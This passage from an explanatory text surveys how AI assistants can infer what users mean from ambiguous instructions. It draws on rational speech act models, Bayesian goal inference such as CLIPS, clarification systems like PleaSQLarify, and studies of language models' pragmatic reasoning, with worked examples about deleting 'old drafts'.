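Frank and Goodman tested the model on 745 people online, each of whom saw one set of three objects and spread a $100 bet over the possible answers. One group saw a marked object and bet on which word a speaker would use for it. A second group imagined a speaker using a word they didn't know and bet on which object the speaker meant. These bets measured the prior. A third group made the same bet after being given a real word, such as "blue". *Supplementary Materials for Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games* (2012) sets α to 1 and treats all words as taking equal effort to say.

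The predictions closely matched the average bets, with a correlation of .98 for speakers and .99 for listeners, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Some of the listener predictions were trivial, because the word fit only one object or ruled one out. Without those, the correlation for listeners was still .87.

But a high correlation doesn't show that the speaker step contributed to the fit. *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games* (Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues, 2021) examined the items in the original test and found that in about a third of them, the word alone picked out one object. In about 40%, reasoning about the speaker couldn't have settled which object was meant. Only the remaining quarter could distinguish the model from a simpler one, and Frank and Goodman hadn't made that comparison.

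Sikos and colleagues therefore used a baseline that keeps the prior and the literal meaning but drops the speaker's preference for informative words. It takes the prior and shares it out among the objects that the word fits, which is the same as setting α to 0. They ran three experiments, with 3,374 people in the first (split between speakers, listeners and people who only supplied the prior). These are the correlations with listeners' choices, leaving out the trivial predictions:

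| Listener data | Baseline | Rational speech act model |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, all sets | .61 | .52 |
| Experiment 1, only sets where the models disagree | .84 | .69 |
| Experiment 2, colour words | .26 | .40 |
| Experiment 2, shape words | .30 | .22 |
| Experiment 3, all sets | .81 | .80 |

The baseline was significantly better in both rows for the first experiment, and for shape words in the second. The full model was significantly better only for colour words in the second experiment, which used only sets like the blue square case. In the third, Sikos and colleagues tried to make people care more about the answer by telling them that a supervillain had planted a bomb in their city. People found this version more engaging, but the two models performed about equally well.

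Sets like one with two identical blue boots and a blue mitt show why the baseline did so well. The word was "blue". A speaker who meant the mitt could have said "mitt", so the speaker step favours the boots. Yet 79% of listeners in the first experiment chose the mitt, presumably because it was the odd one out. So did 69% of the group that heard only something incomprehensible. With that 69% as the prior, the full model gives the mitt about 58%, while the baseline leaves it at 69%. The full model favours the mitt only because the prior outweighs the speaker step. When Sikos and colleagues removed the prior, the full model's predictions for sets like this were almost exactly backwards, with a correlation of −.99.

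In sets like the blue square case, listeners who heard a colour word split evenly in the first experiment. In versions of the later two experiments, they chose the object that is more likely under the model 64% and 61% of the time, close to the 60% worked out above. With shape words, they more often chose the other object. Sikos and colleagues suggest that people expect a noun, and that an adjective on its own surprises them into thinking about why the speaker chose it. The basic model cannot explain the difference, because it treats both kinds of word alike.

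The baseline also includes some reasoning about speakers, as Sikos and colleagues acknowledge, because people in the prior-only group still had to guess which object a speaker was likely to mention. They dispute the narrower claim that listeners consider what else the speaker could have said, which most people apparently don't do in these one-off web games.

### Speakers are more helpful than listeners assume

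The speaker half of the model performed much better. In the first experiment of Sikos and colleagues, its predictions correlated at .93 with speakers' choices. Given a blue boot, a blue mitt and a green boot, people referring to the mitt said "mitt" 94% of the time, and people referring to the green boot said "green" 90% of the time. For the blue boot, where neither word was better, 32% said "blue" and 68% said "boot".

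The listeners inferred less from the speakers' words than these figures allow. With equal priors, someone who knew how often speakers said "blue" for each object would give the blue boot a probability of .32 / (.32 + .06), or about 84%, after hearing "blue". For "boot", the same calculation gives .68 / (.68 + .10), or about 87%. The listeners in that experiment chose the blue boot about half the time for either word.

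This is encouraging for an assistant, which is usually the listener. It doesn't have to copy human listeners, and it can benefit from a speaker model as long as users choose their words informatively.

Whether they do so outside a game is less certain. The speakers in these experiments could see all the objects the listener might choose. Yung, Jungbluth and Demberg (2021), in *Limits to the Rational Production of Discourse Connectives*, asked people to choose a linking word such as "since", which can mean either "because" or "from the time that". When the screen listed the endings the listener might expect, speakers avoided the ambiguous word more often if it also fit one of the wrong endings. When speakers had to work out for themselves what the listener might expect, the effect disappeared. A user typing an instruction is mostly in this second position, because nothing on the screen lists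 the other things an assistant might take the instruction to mean.

### The old drafts again

The same method applies to the three readings of "Delete the old drafts": the grant report drafts (A), drafts from before this year (B) and all but the newest versions (C). All the numbers here are illustrative. Because of the conversation about the grant report, the assistant assigns prior probabilities of .6 to A, .3 to B and .1 to C.

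The likelihoods depend on what else the user could have said. Someone who means A could easily say "the grant drafts" or just "those drafts", so suppose they say "Delete the old drafts" with probability .3. For someone who means B, "old" is close to the point and anything more exact is longer, so the figure is .5. Someone who means C would more naturally say "keep only the latest versions", so it is .2. (These don't need to add up to one, because each is a share of what a different person might say.)

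| Reading | Prior | Likelihood | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: grant report drafts | .6 | .3 | .18 | .51 |
| B: drafts from before this year | .3 | .5 | .15 | .43 |
| C: all but the newest versions | .1 | .2 | .02 | .06 |

The products add up to .35, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. A is still the best guess, because the context favours it over B by two to one. But the wording favours B over A by five to three, so the assistant is less sure of A than it was before the user spoke. An assistant that acted on A would be wrong almost half the time.

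### What someone has to supply

The arithmetic is easy once the inputs are known. In an experiment, the design supplies most of them, since the researcher chooses the objects and the words and can ask a separate group of people for the prior. For a real instruction, somebody has to decide which readings to consider, which other wordings the user might have chosen, how probable each reading was beforehand, how much effort each wording takes and how high α should be.

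Leaving out a reading does the most damage, because nothing in the calculation shows that it is missing. If nobody had thought of B, the products would be .18 and .02, and the assistant would be 90% sure of A, far more confident than it was when it knew about B.

Forgetting a wording also distorts the answer. If the modeller overlooks "the grant drafts", the likelihood for A doubles to .6 and its posterior rises from .51 to .68, because the assistant no longer counts the user's failure to choose that clearer wording as evidence against A. Scontras and colleagues report that researchers have no agreed method for choosing the alternative wordings. They suggest taking them from linguistic theory where it gives clear guidance, and otherwise at least making sure that the list plausibly reflects what the speaker had in mind.

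Small errors in the prior can matter too. If A's prior were .55 and B's .35, the products would be .165 and .175, and B would become the best guess. Nobody is likely to know the prior for an instruction like this to within five percentage points.

Differences in effort can cancel the inference. In the "blue" example, suppose that "circle" took more effort to say than the other words. If the extra effort is set at about .69 (the natural logarithm of 2), it exactly offsets the fact that "circle" is twice as informative, and a listener who hears "blue" again gives each object a probability of .50. A user who is typing on a phone may write "old drafts" only because it's short. Scontras and colleagues also describe a variant in which some wordings come to mind more easily. Unlike the influence of effort, the influence of this ease doesn't grow as the speaker becomes more rational.

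The choice of α is the hardest to justify. Researchers usually fit it to their data, and Scontras and colleagues say that its value generally has no direct theoretical meaning. Yet raising α increased the probability of the blue square from .60 to .89. An assistant that acts only when it is at least 80% sure would therefore hold back with the lower α and go ahead with the higher one, after hearing the same word. The right value presumably also differs between people. Human listeners seem to allow for this, since *Beliefs About the Speaker’s Reasoning Ability Influence Pragmatic Interpretation*, which used children and adults as the speakers, reports that listeners' interpretation of a message depends on how well they think the speaker can reason. A hurried user's wording is weaker evidence of what they mean than a careful user's, so an assistant should use a lower α for the hurried user.

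### Letting the user see the readings

One response to these problems is to have a language model generate the possible readings and let the user choose among them. *PLEASQLARIFY* (Chan, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2026) describes a system of this kind that turns questions in ordinary English into SQL, the standard language for database queries. The paper cites a collection of 2,459 conversations in which people asked SQL experts to write queries for them, and 31.9% of these contained a request that the expert needed to clarify.

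They trace much of the trouble to mismatched priors. A user who asks "What products do we sell?" may want a list of product names, while the system is more likely to show every column of the sales table. The question seems clear to the user, who doesn't know there is another likely reading to rule out.

PleaSQLarify first has a language model write up to 50 queries for the same question. It runs them all on a test database and groups those with similar results, since two queries that return the same table represent the same intention. It then looks for features that distinguish the groups, such as whether a query includes a certain column, and asks the user about the one that should reduce the uncertainty most. After each yes-or-no answer, it discards the queries that don't match and groups the rest again.

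Chan and colleagues tested the method on AMBROSIA, a collection of deliberately ambiguous database questions, with a simulated user who answered according to one of the known readings. The method often narrowed the candidates to queries with essentially the same result within three to five questions. Asking about features at random, or starting with the most likely one, could take many more. In a separate study with twelve people, the system helped them notice readings of their own questions that they hadn't anticipated.

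The simulated user always answers correctly, which real people won't. The questions are about pieces of SQL, so Chan and colleagues expect the current version to suit mainly people who can read SQL. The system also makes less use of the speaker model than the paper's theory suggests. It considers only the readings in the language model's 50 attempts, and no step works out what else the user might have typed. If none of the attempts matches what the user wanted, no series of yes-or-no answers will produce it. But the user can see the list, so they may notice that their reading is missing.

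### When the machine leaves things out

An assistant can also use a speaker model to decide what it can safely leave unsaid, but this works only if people infer the rest. They may not, since listeners in the web games seldom reasoned about the speaker. Research cited in *Must AI Spell It Out?* (Das, Demberg and Feit, 2026) also found that people inferred less from an ambiguous message when they believed it came from ChatGPT rather than an adult, even though they rated ChatGPT's abilities highly.

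Das and colleagues had 114 people monitor four simulated delivery drones. The screen showed 24 changing numbers, six for each drone, and participants had to click any that became critical during scenes of about 17 seconds. Before each scene, a briefing told them about either most of the coming problems or only a few. For half of the participants, a voice assistant announced each problem in full ("drone 3, battery low"), in order, until it ran out of speaking time. For the other half, the assistant used an extended rational speech act model to plan what to say. If the briefing had already covered drone 3's battery, it might say only "battery low" and use the time saved for something else.

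People coped well with the shorter alerts. By the end of the scene, they had clicked a correct number after 95.3% of them, compared with 97.9% of the full alerts from the same assistant. They also responded about half a second sooner, measured from the start of the alert. Overall, people with the planning assistant caught 85.8% of the problems, while those with the other assistant caught 78.5%.

It is less clear that participants used what they already knew to work out what the alerts left unsaid. Das and colleagues estimate that someone relying only on the words would have picked a correct number 29% of the time. But participants could see the numbers, so after hearing "battery low" they could have checked the four batteries without remembering anything from the briefing. A click also counted as correct if it hit any critical number that the alert could have referred to.

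The pattern of the gains also casts doubt on the idea that people benefited by using their knowledge to complete short messages. Detection rose clearly in the scenes with little briefing, from 74.5% to 86.0%, but after a full briefing the difference was only 3.3 points and could have been chance. If the benefit came from people's knowledge, those who knew most should have gained most, as earlier simulations had predicted. The planning assistant also chose better what to mention, announcing 94.1% of the problems that the briefing had left out, against 38.3% for the other assistant. Das and colleagues accept that their experiment can't separate the effect of shorter messages from that of better selection and timing.

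The drone screen also let people check their interpretation immediately, which a message such as "Old drafts deleted" does not. A user who meant B will assume that the assistant did B, even if it deleted only the drafts of the grant report, and may not find out until they next open the folder.

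## Inferring the goal from words and actions together

Users are usually in the middle of a task when they give an instruction, and their actions can reveal what they mean. Suppose two players are working together in a maze and one says "Can you pass me the red key?" when there are three red keys. The words fit all three equally well, so a model of how speakers choose words cannot distinguish between them. But the player has been walking towards a yellow gem, and only one of the keys makes sense for that route, so anyone who had been watching would know which key to fetch.

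In *Infer Human's Intentions Before Following Natural Language Instructions*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) describe a woman who is tidying up and asks a robot, "Could you pass that from the sofa?" She has just put several books into a box, so she probably wants a book from the sofa.

Both cases call for *inverse planning*, which works backward from actions to the goal that would make them sensible. The maze example comes from *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024), which combines inverse planning with a language model in a method called *cooperative language-guided inverse plan search* (CLIPS).

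### A shared goal that only one side knows

CLIPS treats the situation as an *assistance game*, in which a person and an assistant work towards the same goal and share the effort of reaching it, but only the person knows the goal. The assistant has to work it out from what the person does and, in this version of the game, from what the person says.

Exact solutions to such games are usually out of reach, because each side's best move depends on how the other side will interpret it. They also assume that people are better strategists than they probably are. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore fix a model of how the person behaves and have the assistant do the best it can if that model is right. The model runs from a goal to a sentence:

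1. The player has one of several possible goals, such as reaching the yellow gem. The assistant gives every goal the same prior.
2. The player makes a *joint plan*, which covers what both players should do to reach the goal. The player simply expects the assistant to do its part, which avoids the regress of each reasoning about the other's reasoning.
3. The player acts on the plan, mostly choosing actions that keep the cost low.
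4. If the player decides to speak, they turn part of the plan into a short command.
5. The player puts the command into ordinary English.

The choice of actions is *noisily rational*, meaning that people tend to take the cheaper option but don't always do so. If *s* is the current situation, *g* the goal and *a* a possible action, then

$$P(a \mid s, g) = \frac{\exp\big(-\beta\,Q_g(s,a)\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(-\beta\,Q_g(s,a')\big)}$$

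*Q*<sub>g</sub>(*s*, *a*) is the estimated total cost of reaching the goal if the next action is *a*. The parameter β (beta) sets how reliably the player picks the lower-cost action, much as α did for the choice of words. If going right would lead to a total cost of 10 and going left to 12, the player goes right with probability .88 when β is 1 and .62 when β is .25. CLIPS uses 33 values of β between 1/8 and 32 and weights them by how well they fit what the player has done so far.

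To form a command, the model filters the upcoming actions in the joint plan, keeping only those that people would bother to mention, such as picking up a key or unlocking a door. It then selects a few of these at random (at most three in the maze). The command gives only a key's colour, so it can be ambiguous even when the player has a particular key in mind. This account of speakers is cruder than the rational speech act model because the player doesn't compare wordings by how well a listener would understand them.

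Given 18 examples of commands paired with English sentences, the language model calculates how probable the player's exact sentence would be for each command the player might have had in mind, but it doesn't determine what the player wants.

### Working back to the goal

The assistant now applies Bayes' rule. For each goal, it multiplies the prior by the probability of every action *a*<sub>t</sub> and every sentence *u*<sub>t</sub> it has observed:

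$$P(g \mid a_{1:T}, u_{1:T}) \propto P(g)\prod_{t=1}^{T} P(a_t \mid s_t, g)\,P(u_t \mid s_t, g)$$

A simplified example with illustrative numbers shows why combining words and actions helps. The yellow gem is on the right behind a red door, the green gem is on the left behind another red door, and the blue gem is on the right behind a blue door. The player steps to the right and asks for the red key. Each gem is equally likely to be the goal beforehand, so the priors cancel.

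| Goal | Probability of the step | Probability of the words | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow gem | .88 | .10 | .088 | .81 |
| Green gem | .12 | .10 | .012 | .11 |
| Blue gem | .88 | .01 | .009 | .08 |

Based on the words alone, the yellow and green gems would each have a 48% probability, and based on the step alone, the yellow and blue gems would each have 47%. Together, the words and the step make the yellow gem about 81% probable. Because every goal comes with a plan, the assistant can also infer which red key it should pick up.

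The assistant doesn't simply act on the most probable goal. It chooses the action with the lowest expected cost, averaged over all the goals that are still possible:

$$a^{*} = \arg\min_{a} \sum_{g} P(g \mid \text{evidence})\,Q_g(s,a)$$

In one test problem, the player asks the assistant to unlock "the red door", but there are two. One gives the quicker route to the blue gem, the more likely goal, but opening it would put the green gem out of reach. The other leads to both gems. Suppose, for illustration, that the goal is blue with probability .7 and green with probability .3. Opening the quicker door has a loss of 8 if the goal is blue and 50 if it is green, for an expected loss of 20.6. Opening the other door has a loss of 10 either way, so the assistant opens that one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared this assistant with one that picks a goal at random according to the posterior and then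 pursues it, which opened the quicker door 66% of the time.

How well averaging over goals works depends on how accurate the probabilities are, though. In the one maze problem where CLIPS inferred the wrong goal, it confidently did the wrong thing, while the assistant that picked goals at random sometimes helped by chance.

### Why the assistant's own moves are not evidence

The joint plan specifies the assistant's actions as well as the player's, but the assistant should not treat its own actions as evidence of the player's goal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of an assistant that has not moved yet. Standing still makes sense under a joint plan in which the player needs no help, so an assistant that treats its own stillness as evidence will conclude that the player's goal requires no help, and will keep standing still.

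The error grows quickly. Suppose, again for illustration, that the joint plan has the assistant waiting on each turn with probability .9 if no help is needed and .3 if it is. After three turns of waiting, the likelihoods are .729 and .027, so the assistant now favours "no help needed" by 27 to one. Yet it has learned nothing, because it waited only because it did not know the goal, not because the player's plan called for it to wait.

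CLIPS avoids this by leaving the probability of the assistant's own actions out of the product. The assistant still accounts for how those actions changed the maze, since that affects what the player will sensibly do next. An outside observer watching two people who both know the goal can infer the goal from both people's actions.

An assistant can easily make the same mistake with files. If it responds to "Delete the old drafts" by opening the grant report's folder, it shouldn't become more confident in reading A, that the user meant the drafts of the grant report, just because it is now working in that folder. If the user sees this and carries on without objecting, that is some evidence for A, because it is the user's action rather than the assistant's.

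### How well it worked

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested CLIPS on 30 problems in the maze game (Doors, Keys & Gems) and 25 in VirtualHome, a simulated household. In a typical household problem, someone puts three plates on the table and says, "Could you get the forks and knives?" The assistant has to work out that it should bring three of each. The maze had four possible goals, and the household scenes had six to twelve.

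They compared CLIPS with versions of itself that used only the actions or only the words. They also tested GPT-4V, OpenAI's image-reading model at the time, and a "literal listener", which used a language model to turn the sentence into a command without considering the player's goal. The table gives the average probability each method assigned to the true goal, then its precision and recall in choosing the right help (for example, which keys to pick up).

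| Method | Maze: true goal | Maze: help | Household: true goal | Household: help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | .74 | .97 / .97 | .63 | .87 / 1.00 |
| Words only | .55 | .90 / .83 | .37 | .59 / .96 |
| Actions only | .31 | .43 / .40 | .25 | .61 / .84 |
| Literal listener (better version) | – | .65 / .54 | – | .64 / .70 |
| GPT-4V | .29 | .39 / .37 | – | – |
| Human raters | .67 | .83 / .85 | – | – |

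No method could have scored 1 on the true goal, because some problems deliberately left several goals possible. Online, 100 people each judged 15 of the maze problems. CLIPS's goal probabilities had a correlation of .93 with these raters' average answers, and its choices of help had a correlation of .96.

The player's actions up to the time of the request did little better than guessing among the four gems. When the assistant could keep updating as the player moved on, the actions-only version's precision on the maze rose from .43 to .88 and its recall from .40 to .90. Actions eventually reveal the goal, and the main benefit of the words is that the assistant can help sooner.

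The comparison with GPT-4V has little bearing on current systems. GPT-4V saw only the last frame of each animation and often misread it, inventing labels and missing which gem was behind which door. It therefore failed largely because it didn't see the maze correctly, and later models have replaced it. OpenAI has also withdrawn the small language model that CLIPS used for the maze, so nobody can reproduce the figures exactly.

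The test conditions favoured CLIPS in some ways. The researchers wrote the problems to cover cases where words and actions are each ambiguous. They also set the expected level of rationality separately for the household problems, to match the less efficient behaviour in them. Once the assistant stepped in, it was helping a program rather than a real person, and the program followed joint plans, which is roughly how CLIPS assumes people behave.

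### Beyond a short list of goals

CLIPS needs a complete list of possible goals in advance, and it checks each one. This works for four gems but not for everything a user might want done with a shared folder. The researchers also had to specify which actions are worth mentioning. The worlds are small enough for a planner to evaluate every option, and the assistant can see everything that happens in them.

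The uniform prior is another simplification, and later work shows how much a better prior can help. Wan and colleagues used *HandMeThat* (2023), a benchmark of ambiguous household requests. When the person's earlier actions could settle what a request meant, a small model trained on the benchmark succeeded 74% of the time, compared with 80% for people and 36% for a carefully prompted GPT-4 Turbo. The small model's success rate fell to 55% without a separate step for predicting what the person was asking for, which supports inferring intent before choosing an action.

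But when nothing in the scene could resolve an ambiguous request, the best version of the small model succeeded 51% of the time and people only 30%. The small model had presumably learned which goals were common in the benchmark, which people could not have known. GPT-4 Turbo lost points by making reasonable guesses that matched no goal in the benchmark, such as fetching a radish for someone making soup. An assistant that has worked with one user for months could similarly learn that user's habits, although those habits may not apply to anyone else.

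*Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that infers a person's goal without a fixed list of possible goals. In the cooking task, a person says something vague like "I want something sweet and healthy" and starts fetching ingredients. A language model proposes dishes, scores each one by how well it fits the person's words and actions, and revises the list after every step. The robot then plans a few steps ahead and chooses the action that best supports the likely dishes.

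In 967 simulated runs, this method's top guess was right 57.5% of the time, barely better than the 56.7% for a rival method that used only dialogue. But this method's top three guesses included the true dish 98% of the time, compared with 90% for the rival, and it made 4.9 mistakes per run, compared with 13.4. Actions therefore helped the robot avoid useless steps more than they helped it name the dish. The top guess became much more accurate, at 75% to 79%, only when the robot could also ask questions.

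This improves on a list of four gems, but the simulated cooks used only 30 recipes, kept to one goal and never made a mistake. Ghose and colleagues also ran three trials with people. In one, the person asked for "something quick" and began making a smoothie, and the robot started blending before all the ingredients were in.

Other successors replace the planner with a language model. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025), the language model proposes what someone might prefer and estimates how likely each action would be, and the method then computes the posterior with ordinary arithmetic. Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues (2026), in *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals*, do something similar for a person and a robot who build a block structure together, each seeing a different drawing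 of it. For every drawing the person might have, a language model predicts what they would do, then compares this with what they did. The pairs needed fewer steps than when the robot skipped this inference, and people trusted the robot more. The study had only five participants, all graduate students, so the result is at best promising.

A language model can miss evidence that a planner would find. In some of the reasoning excerpts in *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026), the model sees one action and gives every goal the same likelihood, reasoning that a single action isn't enough to go on. That is correct only if the action would be equally sensible for every goal. A planner checks this by comparing the effort needed to reach each goal, and even one step often makes some goals harder to reach.

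Newer models have narrowed the gap. In *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025) had a language model write the rules of a situation as a program, then used conventional software for the inverse planning. On a two-player version of the maze, this combined method's results correlated with human judgments at .78. OpenAI's reasoning model o3, working directly from the pictures and text, reached .81. But when the rules were changed so that one key opened every door of its colour, o3's correlation fell to .52, while the combined method's was .75. Both o3 and the language model in the combined method are now old, so the sizes of these gaps may have changed. The words in these tests also described the game rather than making requests, so the tests measured the reading of actions more than the following of instructions.

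### What an assistant can see on a screen

A software assistant can't usually see where a user is looking or pointing, but it may have access to other signs of what they are attending to:

| On the screen | Closest counterpart between people | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The open file and the part in view | Where the speaker is looking | The user may have left it open from an earlier task |
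| Selected text or files | Pointing | The selection may be left over from copying something |
| The cursor | A hand resting near an object | It may only mark the last click |
| Recent edits, renamed or moved files | What the speaker has just been doing | The user may have finished with that task |

Suppose the user selects three drafts of the grant report before typing "Delete the old drafts". Say people do this with probability .4 if they mean A, and .1 if they mean B (every draft from before this year) or C (all but the newest versions). Multiplying these probabilities into the earlier calculation raises the probability of A from .51 to about .81. The rise would be smaller if the user had selected the files during the earlier conversation, because the selection and the conversation would overlap as evidence.

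*EDIT-Bench* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested two of these signs. The researchers collected real requests from programmers who highlighted some code and typed an instruction, which could be as short as "fix this". They turned 109 of the requests into problems with automatic tests, and translations brought the total to 540. Seven leading models of the time attempted the problems with and without the extra information.

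Telling the models which code the user had highlighted improved results for five of the seven, by 0.4 to 3.5 percentage points, and worsened them for the other two. The average gain was only about 0.7 points. Adding the cursor position to the highlighting helped two models, made no difference to one and hurt four, including one that dropped by nearly 12 points.

The highlighting may matter more than this suggests. A model could know exactly which part of the code the user meant and still fail because it couldn't write the solution. In many cases, the instruction and the file may also have been enough to identify that part. The differences are also small for a set made up mostly of translations of the same 109 problems. The cursor probably added so little because users had to highlight code to make a request, which normally leaves the cursor at the edge of the highlighted text. Chi and colleagues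 did not test recent edits, which are the closest thing on this list to the movements CLIPS used in the maze.

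## Language models as interpreters

Most assistants are now built on language models, so they can read an instruction, the conversation and the open files without a planner or a fixed list of goals. Developers can use this ability in three ways. The model can choose one reading and act on it. It can produce many readings, which other software groups by the action each requires. Or, as in CLIPS, it can supply probabilities to a Bayesian calculation that weighs the readings.

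### Acting on one reading

Acting on one reading of an instruction requires only the instruction, its context and a single run of the model. For example, if a user says "Delete the old drafts" after a conversation about the grant report, the model deletes the old drafts of that report. How often this goes wrong depends on how well the model infers what people imply, which the best recent models do well.

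Cao, Korhonen and Liu (2026), in *PILAPS*, gave eight models 1,886 multiple-choice questions about implied meaning, half in English and half in Mandarin. Some questions used short scenes written for the purpose, while 60 in each language used longer dialogue from a television comedy. Google's Gemini-3.5-Flash did best, averaging 93.5% across the English tasks. These are the English scores for the three tasks that used both kinds of material:

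| Task | Gemini, written scenes | Gemini, TV dialogue | Eight-model average, TV dialogue | Native speakers, TV dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humour | 100% | 78% | 42% | 66% |
| Irony | 97% | 95% | 54% | 85% |
| Broken maxims | 98% | 87% | 53% | 79% |

Every model did worse on the television dialogue. The average model scored far below the native speakers, but Gemini scored above them on all three tasks. There were only ten English speakers, all from one university. The characters had new names but the dialogue kept its original wording, so a model may have recognised the scripts. Several of the eight models were also small or old. Still, a general claim that language models cannot understand implied meaning no longer fits the evidence.

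Literal readings made up a larger share of the models' errors on the television dialogue than of people's. The gap was widest for irony in Mandarin, where literal answers made up 76% of the models' errors and 15% of the native speakers'. Asking a model to think about the speaker's state of mind before answering reduced literal errors, but often led to a different wrong reading. It raised the English average of the older Llama-3.3-70B from 66.8% to 70.6% and lowered Gemini's from 93.5% to 91.8%. *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (Sato, Kawano and Yoshino, 2025) reports that a similar approach, adding summaries of theories such as Grice's to the prompt, improved scores by up to 9.6%. Such prompts seem to help mainly models that would otherwise miss the implication.

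These tests also make the task easier by listing the possible readings. In actual use, an assistant gets no such list, so it has to think of reading B (every draft from before this year) itself.

A language model may favour readings that are common in the text it learned from. *Embers of autoregression* (2024) explains this with Bayes' rule. When several outputs fit an input, a model that looks for the most probable one will lean towards outputs that are common in general. If most writing about old drafts is about superseded versions, the model may lean towards reading C (all but the newest versions), regardless of what this user was just discussing.

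The user also can't see how close the decision was. The assistant deletes the same files whether the second most likely reading had a probability of 2% or 43%.

### Sampling many readings

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so running the same prompt 20 times can give different readings. Many will differ only in wording, such as "remove the drafts of the grant report" and "clear out the grant drafts", which call for deleting the same files and so belong in one group. An assistant could group readings by their results, much as PleaSQLarify did with database queries, by listing the files each reading would delete without actually deleting them. If the folder contains only grant report drafts from last year, readings A (the grant report drafts) and B would delete the same files, so the assistant doesn't have to choose between them.

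Suppose, for illustration, that 14 of the 20 samples call for A, 5 for B and 1 for C. The shares are .70, .25 and .05. Researchers often summarise such a spread as *semantic entropy*, which measures uncertainty over meanings and ignores differences in wording:

$$H = -\sum_r p_r \log_2 p_r$$

The entropy here is about 1.08 bits. It would be zero if every sample agreed, and 1.58 bits if the three readings were equally common.

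This takes 20 runs plus the work of comparing them, and it can still miss a reading that the model never produces. Alternatively, the model can list several readings in one run, with an answer for each, so that the user can choose. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) describes a model trained to do this. Annotators checked 172 of its pairs of readings and answers, drawn from two sets of ambiguous questions, and judged that the stated reading fitted the answer in 90.0% of cases in one set and 91.7% in the other. So a user can usually tell what each answer assumes, but these figures don't measure how often the list includes what the user meant.

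### Scoring wordings inside a calculation

In an explicit calculation, the language model supplies the likelihoods for Bayes' rule. For each reading, a prompt describes a user who wants exactly that, and the model gives the probability that this user would write "Delete the old drafts". The earlier illustrative likelihoods of .3, .5 and .2 could come from such prompts. Somebody still has to supply the readings and the prior. If the calculation compares alternative wordings, the model has to score every combination of reading and wording, so three readings and ten wordings need 30 scores. Many commercial models don't provide word probabilities, so developers have to estimate them by sampling.

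A developer who needs likelihoods can easily ask the model for posteriors instead. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) prompts the model for "likelihood scores" that add up to 1, each giving the probability that an interpretation is correct. In Bayes' rule, these are posteriors. A developer who took them for likelihoods and multiplied them by the prior would count the prior twice. In the drafts example, the model might correctly report .51, .43 and .06. Multiplying these by the priors of .6, .3 and .1 and rescaling them to add up to 1 would give about .69, .29 and .01, making the assistant much more confident in A without any new evidence.

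A language model may also have done the reasoning that the calculation is meant to add. *On the Same Wavelength?* (2025) tested this with a party game. A speaker sees a number from 0 to 100 on a scale between two opposites, such as hot and cold, and gives a short clue, such as "early winter". The listener guesses the number. The study used 100 problems and collected 40 human guesses for each clue. It tested 708 people, as well as models including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

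As listeners, the largest models were almost as accurate as people. Using a model as the literal listener in a rational speech act calculation did not significantly improve accuracy. The researchers found that some models were already comparing possible clues in their written reasoning, and they suspect that the models' guesses were too concentrated for the calculation to change them much.

The earlier "blue" example shows how concentrated guesses can have this effect. A literal listener that starts evenly split between the blue square and the blue circle gives the square .60 after considering what else the speaker could have said. If a model instead starts with .99 for the circle and .01 for the square, the same step lowers the circle only to .96, because the speaker's choice of word is still evidence for the square but is too weak to overturn near-certainty.

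The calculation helped more when the model had to give the clue. The model proposed 32 clues, and the calculation favoured those that a simulated listener would understand. People guessing from clues the model had reasoned about step by step missed the target by an average of 14.2 points. Adding the calculation reduced the average miss to 11.6 points, compared with 9.0 for clues from human speakers. Yet the model, acting as listener, had rated its own improved clues above the human ones. A developer who checks an interpreter only against another model could therefore be far too optimistic.

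### Training models to reason about speakers

Training can also build pragmatic reasoning into the model, so that the model doesn't need a calculation at the time of use. In *PragReST*, Park, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models to reason about what a speaker would have said if they had meant something else. This is the reasoning behind the rational speech act model, expressed in words instead of probabilities.

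In the run with Qwen3-14B, the model first generated 6,000 situations, each with a question and an answer about something implied. It rated its own questions and discarded half. It then answered the rest, following instructions to compare the speaker's words with plausible alternatives. Park and colleagues kept the answers that the model judged correct and trained it to reproduce them without the instructions. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to reward new answers that the model judged correct.

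They tested the trained model on three existing sets of questions with right and wrong answers:

| Test | Before training | Same training, no comparison of alternatives | PragReST | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PragMega (several kinds of implied meaning) | 81.7% | 84.6% | 85.8% | 86.4% |
| Ludwig (indirect yes-or-no replies) | 82.7% | 84.3% | 86.5% | 86.2% |
| MetoQA (what an indirect expression refers to) | 71.8% | 76.2% | 80.3% | 80.0% |

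The average gain was 5.5 percentage points. Training without comparing alternatives produced a gain of 3.0 points, so more than half of the improvement came from practice on implied meaning in general. The extra benefit of comparing alternatives is quite convincing on MetoQA but uncertain on PragMega, where the 1.2-point difference is smaller than the statistical error.

On PragMega, errors where the model missed what the speaker meant fell from 40 to 22, and overly literal errors fell from 30 to 15. Inferences that the context didn't support became no less common, and an assistant that makes them could read too much into an instruction. The method also relies on a model to write the questions and mark its own answers. When Park and colleagues checked 100 of its judgments by hand, 80 matched human judgments.

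### Teaching a model to change its mind

Interpreting a user well also means revising a guess as evidence comes in. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested this with a simulated user who had hidden preferences about the departure time, length, stops and price of flights. In each of five rounds, the model recommended one of three flights and then learned which one the user wanted, but not why.

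The researchers compared the models with the "Bayesian Assistant", a program that starts with 624 equally likely sets of preferences and updates their probabilities using Bayes' rule after each choice.

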